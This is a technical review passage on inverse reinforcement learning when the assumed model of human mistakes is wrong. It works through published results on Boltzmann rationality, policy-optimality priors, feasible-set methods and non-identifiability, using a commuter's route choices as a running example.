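When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, then for any data and any assumed model there is a demonstrator who behaves as closely to the model as one likes but causes a large error in the inferred reward parameters. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only around the exact actions in the data. It constructs the demonstrator to mislead the observer, so it gives little evidence of how often real people would do so.

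The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̃ and θ* are the inferred and true reward parameters. D is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c measures how sharply an action's log probability curves as the rewards change, and the result requires c to be above zero everywhere.

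The limit can be very loose. For the commuter with β = 1 and an unknown value gap, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the gaps the observer considers possible, where p is the probability of the better route. If the gap could be as large as 5, c is 0.0066 and the limit is about 300 × D. A divergence of only 0.01 then allows a typical error of 1.7 in the gap. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the curvature condition fails.

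Their simulations were more reassuring than the formula, because the error in the inferred rewards grew steadily with the error in the model. They tested demonstrators who were myopic, had false beliefs about the environment, or were still learning. They simulated the learners by stopping an agent's training early.

They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation. The observer inferred the pad's position more accurately the closer its model was to the imitation.

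This is encouraging, but the test is narrow. The observer had to infer only one unknown number, and the models were improved by mixing in the right answer. A real modeller might instead fix one bias and leave another untouched.

### Which errors leave the ordering of policies intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an observer with unlimited data can still get right when using the wrong model. Their stricter standard requires the inferred rewards to rank every pair of policies in the same order as the true rewards, while the weaker one requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

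For a softmax over Q*, they proved that a wrong β is the only error in the model of behaviour that preserves the ordering of policies. This holds even if the true β differs for each reward function. The ordering stays the same because a wrong β only multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive number.

The weaker standard allows many more errors. The inferred rewards have the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. The tired commuter meets this condition, so a softmax observer still infers rewards under which the right route is optimal at both forks. But the observer also infers that the morning mistake is the worse one. If she could get only one fork right, the observer would advise her to choose the morning fork, although the other matters more. The myopic agent fails even the weaker condition, because its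 most frequent action isn't optimal.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can break both standards. Suppose a commuter can accept a new job or decline it, and declining is worth 0. One reward function gives her 1 on accepting and nothing afterwards. Another gives her 10 on accepting and −1 on every later day. At γ = 0.90 the job is worth 1 under both, so they predict the same behaviour. At γ = 0.91 it is still worth 1 under the first but −0.11 under the second, which makes declining the better choice. An observer who assumes 0.90 when the true value is 0.91 could therefore infer the wrong reward function.

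This describes what the observer can guarantee, not what usually happens. A prior that favours small rewards would make the second reward function less probable. Skalse and Abate also note that the problem with γ disappears if only one transition in the environment can have a reward.

In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the errors can be. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1.

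The result is less alarming than it sounds. At β = 1, a commuter with a value gap of 0.01 in favour of the river path takes it 50.25% of the time, and one with the same gap in favour of the main road takes the river path 49.75% of the time. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so the distance between their rewards is 1. Yet confusing them loses each commuter only 0.01 in value a morning. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error because they measure the difference between the reward parameters directly. Skalse and Abate object that, under such a measure, two reward functions can be close even when they recommend opposite policies. The result is less of a concern for a modeller who wants to limit the loss on familiar choices than for one who plans to use the rewards in another setting, where a small difference could matter more.

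The confusion between β and the size of the rewards isn't unique to the softmax. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the behaviour a continuous model predicts, the model must predict the same behaviour for every reward function. Shrinking any reward function towards zero would never change the behaviour, so by continuity every reward function would produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero.

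### A wrong β with ten choices and with unlimited data

The theorem that a wrong β does not change the ordering assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and that rewards can take any size. The earlier examples, in which the assumed β greatly changed the observer's confidence, do not meet both conditions, so they do not contradict the theorem.

The commuter's fork shows both effects. Here the observer doesn't know the value gap and starts with a normal prior over it, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares the ten choices, eight of them for the river path, with an unlimited record in which she takes the river path 80% of the time.

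| Assumed β | Confidence that she prefers the river path after ten choices | Inferred gap with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 13.9 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.28 |

With unlimited data, all three observers become certain that she prefers the river path and disagree only about the size of the gap. After ten choices, they also disagree about how sure to be of this preference. At β = 0.1, only a large gap could explain her ten choices well, and large gaps are improbable under the prior.

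If the rewards have an upper limit, a wrong β can cause errors that more data won't correct. Suppose the true gaps at the two forks are 1 and 2, with β = 1, but the observer assumes β = 0.1 and allows no gap above 1. Matching the data would require gaps of 10 and 20. The observer can only set both to 1, so it can't learn that the evening mistake is worse, however long the record.

The table below lists the main symptoms, with a first step for each.

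| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds level off at large gaps | Occasional inattention | Allow a small chance of a random choice |
| The log-odds line misses the origin | Habit or a missing reward | Block the favoured route for a while, or add the missing feature |
| Forks with near-identical options fall on a parallel line | Duplicated options | Group the options |
| β falls as rewards become more distant | Short planning horizon | Refit with a limited horizon |
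| β changes where outcomes are uncertain | False beliefs | Ask or test what the agent expects to happen |
| β rises over time | Learning | Drop the early choices or let β change |
| Too few switches between actions | Habit of repeating the last choice | Add the last choice to the state |
| Loops and detours that lose no reward | Teaching | Check what the demonstrator was asked to do |

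## Replacing the softmax with a prior on optimality or a richer policy model

If an agent's mistakes don't fit a softmax, the smallest change is to let the inverse temperature vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the state, β(s). Like the state weights of Bui and colleagues, β(s) can fit the tired commuter's choices with her true rewards. But her choices at a fork depend only on the product of β(s) and the value gap there, so if every fork has its own free β, the observer can no longer tell which mistake matters more to her. To avoid this, the modeller has to tie β(s) to something shared by many forks, such as the time of day. Even then, no positive β(s) can describe someone who usually takes the worse route.

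### Inferring the policy before the rewards

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drop the softmax form altogether. Their observer first infers the policy from the behaviour alone, and then asks under which rewards that policy would be good enough. The modeller supplies a prior on how much value the agent loses, called a policy-optimality prior. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a prior on policies that makes no reference to rewards, and update it with the observed actions.
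2. Draw K policies, π₁ to π_K, from the resulting posterior.
3. Choose a finite set of candidate reward functions, and compute the loss of each policy under each candidate.
4. Put a prior on the tolerance ε, an upper limit on the agent's loss. With an exponential prior of rate c, the tolerance exceeds ε with probability e^(−cε).
5. For each tolerance, spread belief over the rewards under which the policy loses less than ε.
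6. Average over tolerances and over the K policies.

The loss in step 3 is the largest shortfall in value from any starting state:

ℓ(π, R) = max over s of [ V*(s; R) − V(s; π, R) ]

where V* is the value of an optimal policy for R and V is the value of π. Step 5 uses a base measure λ, which gives each reward function a weight and does the work of a reward prior:

p(R | ε, π) = λ(R) / λ(all rewards with ℓ(π, R) < ε)

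for rewards with a loss below ε, and zero for the others. The posterior is then approximately

p(R | D) ≈ (1/K) × Σᵢ ∫ p(R | ε, πᵢ) × c e^(−cε) dε

The set of acceptable rewards changes only when ε passes one of the computed losses, so the integral is a sum. The interval between neighbouring losses ε₁ < ε₂ has weight e^(−cε₁) − e^(−cε₂).

### The ten choices without a softmax

Suppose the observer starts with a uniform prior on the probability that the commuter takes the river path. After eight trips by the river path and two by the main road, the posterior mean is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.75. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fix her probability of taking the river path at 0.75.

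Under R1 she takes the worse route on a quarter of mornings, so she loses 0.25 a morning. Under R2 she loses 0.75. (The discounted losses are ten times as large when γ is 0.9, but dividing them by ten only changes the unit of c.)

| Tolerance ε | Acceptable rewards | Prior weight at rate 1 | Prior weight at rate 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None | 22% | 91.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | R1 | 31% | 8.2% |
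| Above 0.75 | R1 and R2 | 47% | 0.06% |

For tolerances below 0.25, the formula divides zero by zero. If the observer drops that part of the prior and rescales the rest, the probability of R1 is

1 − ½ × e^(−0.5c)

This is about 0.70 at rate 1 and 0.997 at rate 10.

The second figure deserves little trust, because it comes from the 8% of the prior that the observer kept. A rate of 10 implies an average tolerance of 0.1 a morning, and she does worse than that under both candidate rewards. A rate of 1 has the opposite fault, because it puts 37% of the prior probability on tolerances above 1, although nobody at this fork can lose more than 1 a morning.

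The full method averages over plausible policies instead of fixing one. Under some of those policies, she takes the main road more than half the time, which favours R2. Averaging gives R1 a probability of 0.69 at rate 1 and 0.95 at rate 10. No rate can raise it above 0.967, the posterior probability that she takes the river path more than half the time.

### What the change gains

The modeller must still make an arbitrary choice, now of the rate c and the base measure λ instead of β. The rate depends on the unit of reward, just as β does. With c = 1, doubling both rewards doubles the losses and raises the probability of R1 from 0.70 to 0.82.

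The base measure can cause a worse problem. Suppose the candidates also include a constant reward R0, under which both routes are worth the same. Every policy is then optimal under R0, so its loss is zero and it is acceptable at every tolerance. With equal weights on the three candidates and the policy again fixed at 0.75, rate 1 gives 53% to R0, 31% to R1 and 16% to R2, while rate 10 gives 96% to R0. A stricter prior on loss therefore makes the degenerate rewards that troubled Ng and Russell more probable. By contrast, a softmax with β = 1 favoured R1 over R0 by 6 to 1. One remedy is to measure loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, and to exclude constant rewards, for which that share is undefined.

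In return, the agent's mistakes can follow any pattern. The tired commuter loses 0.1 a day at the morning fork and 0.8 at the evening fork. No single β fits both losses under her true rewards, but a prior on policy optimality only needs to allow a total loss of 0.9 a day.

Persistent errors also do less harm under a prior on policy optimality. The commuter prefers the river path but thinks it is flooded and takes the main road nine mornings in ten. After a hundred mornings, the softmax observer favoured the wrong preference by about 10¹⁶ to 1. With a policy-optimality prior of rate 1, the observer still gives her true preference a probability of about 22%, however long it watches.

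The same caution applies when she isn't mistaken. If unlimited data show that she takes the river path 80% of the time, rate 1 gives R1 a probability of only 73%. A softmax observer becomes certain of R1, but only because a softmax assumes that nobody takes the worse of two routes more often than the better one.

### The sampling bound and the chain task

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also limit the error that comes from using only K sampled policies. If the set of candidate rewards is finite and every reward lies between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 says that the expected error in the estimated value function is at most

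(2 + ½ × √(ln K)) / ((1 − γ) × √K)

With γ = 0.9, values run from 0 to 10. The bound is 3.1 for 100 policies and 0.35 for 10,000. The printed proof applies its main inequality to one state at a time, although the theorem concerns the largest error over all states. Correcting for 1,000 states raises the second bound only from 0.35 to about 0.44. The theorem bounds only sampling error, so it can't show whether the tolerance prior or the base measure was sensible.

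They compared the policy-optimality prior with the softmax prior on the chain task, a standard test problem with five states in a row. The rewards were 0.2 at one end, 1 at the other and 0 in between. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learning program that took a random action 1% of the time. With long demonstrations, the policy-optimality prior consistently led to better policies than an imitator's, while the softmax sampler converged slowly.

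This result is mostly about computation. The policy-optimality method draws policies from their posterior, but the softmax sampler drew rewards and temperatures from the prior, and most of those draws are wasted when there is a lot of data. The demonstrator's random actions also didn't follow a softmax, which may have helped the new method. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf left it out of their larger comparison on random environments.

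The policy-optimality prior is worth trying when there are few candidate rewards, the demonstrations cover the important states, and the modeller has a view about how much value the agent loses. It works poorly in large environments, because a policy prior that ignores rewards leaves the inferred policy close to random in unobserved states. Since the loss is the maximum over all states, those guesses can outweigh the evidence from the demonstrations.

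### Errors that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, keep the usual order, rewards first and then policies, but assign probabilities to whole policies:

p(π | R) ∝ μ(π) × exp(β × J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected discounted reward of the policy, and μ(π) is its weight before rewards are considered. Since J(π) is the best achievable value minus the policy's loss, this is also an exponential penalty on loss. Unlike the method of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, it normalises over policies separately for each reward function.

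Laidlaw and Dragan define μ using an independent Dirichlet distribution in each state, with concentration parameter α. They set α to 0.2 in most of their experiments, which favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, whether or not it is the best one.

Suppose the observer knows that the commuter prefers the river path and expects her to take it 73% of the time. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this corresponds to β = 0.143. If she takes the main road on the first morning, the predicted probability that she takes the river path on the second falls to 24%, and after four such mornings it is 6%. A softmax with a fixed β would still predict 73%, while a prior on β would let the prediction fall towards 50% but never below it.

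Allowing for habits weakens the evidence about preferences. At the same settings, the ten choices favour R1 over R2 by only 2.3 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 for a softmax with a Gamma(1,1) prior. Unlimited data with 80% of trips on the river path would raise the ratio to just 2.4 to 1, because a habit explains such a record almost as well as a preference does. This time the ten choices favour R1 over the constant reward R0, by 1.3 to 1.

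In larger problems, the formula defines a distribution over too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes a state and a random vector z and returns action probabilities, so each value of z gives one policy. Training favours policies with high returns and penalises divergence from the base distribution. A second network, trained on thousands of simulated runs, then predicts a person's next action from their earlier ones.

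They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, a softmax model was no more accurate than random guessing. The new model was nearly as accurate as an imitation model trained on other people's games, although it saw no human data before each episode and the episodes lasted under three minutes. It also produced better assistants than the softmax did when they played with a simulated human partner. Giving the assistants a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if adapting to habits is the main benefit.

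This is strong evidence that consistent errors matter for prediction. But the players' reward was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour under a known reward can't recover the correct reward. The teaching experiments are evidence against a claim this strong, because a model that fit badly recovered rewards better from people who were teaching.

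To compare reward functions, an observer would also need each one's normalising constant. Training omits this constant, which is harmless only while the reward stays fixed. The method's considerable computation is therefore justified when the goal is known and the task is to predict or assist someone. For inferring rewards, the method is practical mainly in problems small enough for the constant to be computed.

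### Learning how the agent plans

A modeller who knows which bias an agent has can build it into the planning equations. The agent's behaviour then sometimes reveals preferences that a perfect planner's behaviour would not. Chan and colleagues give an example of an agent near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer can tell which it prefers.

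In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's planning procedure from data instead of specifying its bias. They used a differentiable planner, a planning program that can be trained by gradient descent. This could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that agents need something between a fully learned planner and a fixed list of known biases.

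That finding depends on the quality of the planners available in 2019, so a better approximation could change it. A modeller can measure the approximation loss by running both planners on simulated agents with known biases. Learning the planner makes sense if this loss is small and there are many demonstrations from people who plan in the same way. With only ten choices from one commuter, it is better to use the data to choose from a short list of plausible biases.

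### Limits on loss instead of probabilities

Kim and colleagues apply their limits on loss to several demonstrators at once. If demonstrator k has a declared limit of ε_k, a reward function R stays in the feasible set when

best average reward under R − demonstrator k's average reward under R ≤ ε_k

for every k. The averages are discounted, and the rewards are non-negative and sum to one. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow.

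A demonstrator who does something new is especially useful. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used 100 state-action pairs between them, and a new one spends 20% of its discounted time on other pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below 0.2/100, or 0.002. They also prove that enough varied demonstrators can narrow the set to rewards under which the optimal policy is nearly optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

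Their case against a softmax with preset temperatures uses a choice between two actions. In the commuter's terms, one careful colleague takes the river path on 99% of mornings and has a declared limit of 0.01. Many others always take the main road and have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing. The baseline converts each limit into a fixed positive β. Even with β = 4.6 for the careful colleague and 0.1 for the others, 46 of the others are enough to make the fitted reward favour the main road. In the feasible-set method, the others can't outweigh her data, however many of them there are.

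The conversion is partly at fault. A limit of 1 means the observer knows nothing about how well someone chooses, but a positive β treats that person's choices as evidence of what is better. Setting β to zero for those colleagues would protect the softmax model too. Estimating β from the choices would not protect it, because the record fits better with a β of zero for the one careful colleague and a large β for everyone else.

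Choosing a reward from the feasible set doesn't ensure the right route either. Rewards of 0.495 for the river path and 0.505 for the main road satisfy every limit here, yet an assistant using them would take the main road every morning. The guarantee allows this because it bounds how much value the right policy loses under the inferred reward, not how much the assistant's policy loses under the true reward.

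From this set, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that best separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. If the baseline always takes the main road, the rule gives the river path a reward of 1. If the baseline picks by coin toss, the reward is 0.495, because the average demonstrator here does worse than a coin toss.

They compared the two approaches on a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcuts. The table gives the value that the truly optimal policy loses under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

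| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more shortcut | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more shortcut | Softmax, β = 1 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single shortcut | Softmax, β = 1 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, 19 out of 20 did not use any given shortcut. The softmax model therefore assigned the shortcuts little value. The comparison is less informative about a softmax with a fitted β, because when rewards sum to one over 2,000 state-action pairs, β = 1 describes nearly random behaviour unless a few pairs hold most of the reward.

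A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. The feasible-set method ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the softmax baseline. A constant reward would have scored 50%.

The approach suits groups of demonstrators with different skills, if there is a defensible way to set the limits. If there isn't, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. That turns the limits into tuning parameters and weakens the guarantees, which assume that no limit excludes the true reward.

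Economists have a stricter test for purchase data. Suppose a shopper buys two teas when tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and two coffees when the prices are reversed. Each time, she could have bought the other pair for half the money. No utility function in which more is always better explains both purchases. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses Afriat's theorem, under which such a utility function exists exactly when the data contain no cycle of such contradictions. If the data pass, the method returns a set of possible utility functions. It is a good choice when an observer can vary prices or budgets, but a single mistaken purchase can make the basic test fail, so noisy data need a statistical version.

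### Why behaviour alone can't identify the rewards

All these replacements assume something about how rewards lead to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's entire policy and looks for pairs (p, R) for which p(R) equals that policy.

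Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since the planner can also return whatever she does there.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three degenerate pairs turn out to be about as simple as possible. For a commuter who always takes the river path, they are:

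- She wants nothing, and her planner returns this policy whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof compares program lengths. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy and takes only a few extra lines of code, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a few more lines, so it comes close to that minimum. The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, since a contrived language could make any chosen pair look simple.

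Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational. These arguments are plausible but informal.

Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If planner p and reward R explain the behaviour, so does the reward −R with a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The second pair takes only a few more symbols to describe, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's preferences from their opposite. At the commuter's fork, R1 with β = 1 and R2 with β = −1 predict the same choices. Every temperature prior considered so far excludes negative β. In Armstrong and Mindermann's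 terms, this exclusion is a normative assumption, which the observer has to bring to the data.

The policy-optimality prior makes it less probable that the commuter always does what she likes least, because her loss would then be as large as possible, but it doesn't rule this out. If she always takes the river path, R2 still has a probability of about 18% at rate 1. The other two degenerate pairs involve no loss, so the prior gives them the highest weight it can. Only the base measure on rewards can make them less probable.

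Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that definitions that also count running time still allow the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but an observer could build others by using one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere.

They are more hopeful about adding modest assumptions. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share assumptions that an algorithm could use. Another proposal is to look inside the agent. Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confidence that he will. Both motives lead to the same action, but a program that computes the odds from the cards differs from one that reads Bob's manner. This works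 only if the observer knows what each part of the program represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

Calibration tasks with known rewards are the most practical help for now. An observer can use them to learn how a person plans as well as how reliable she is, and then interpret her choices elsewhere by assuming she plans the same way there. The extra data is worth collecting whenever a different model of her mistakes would change the observer's conclusion.
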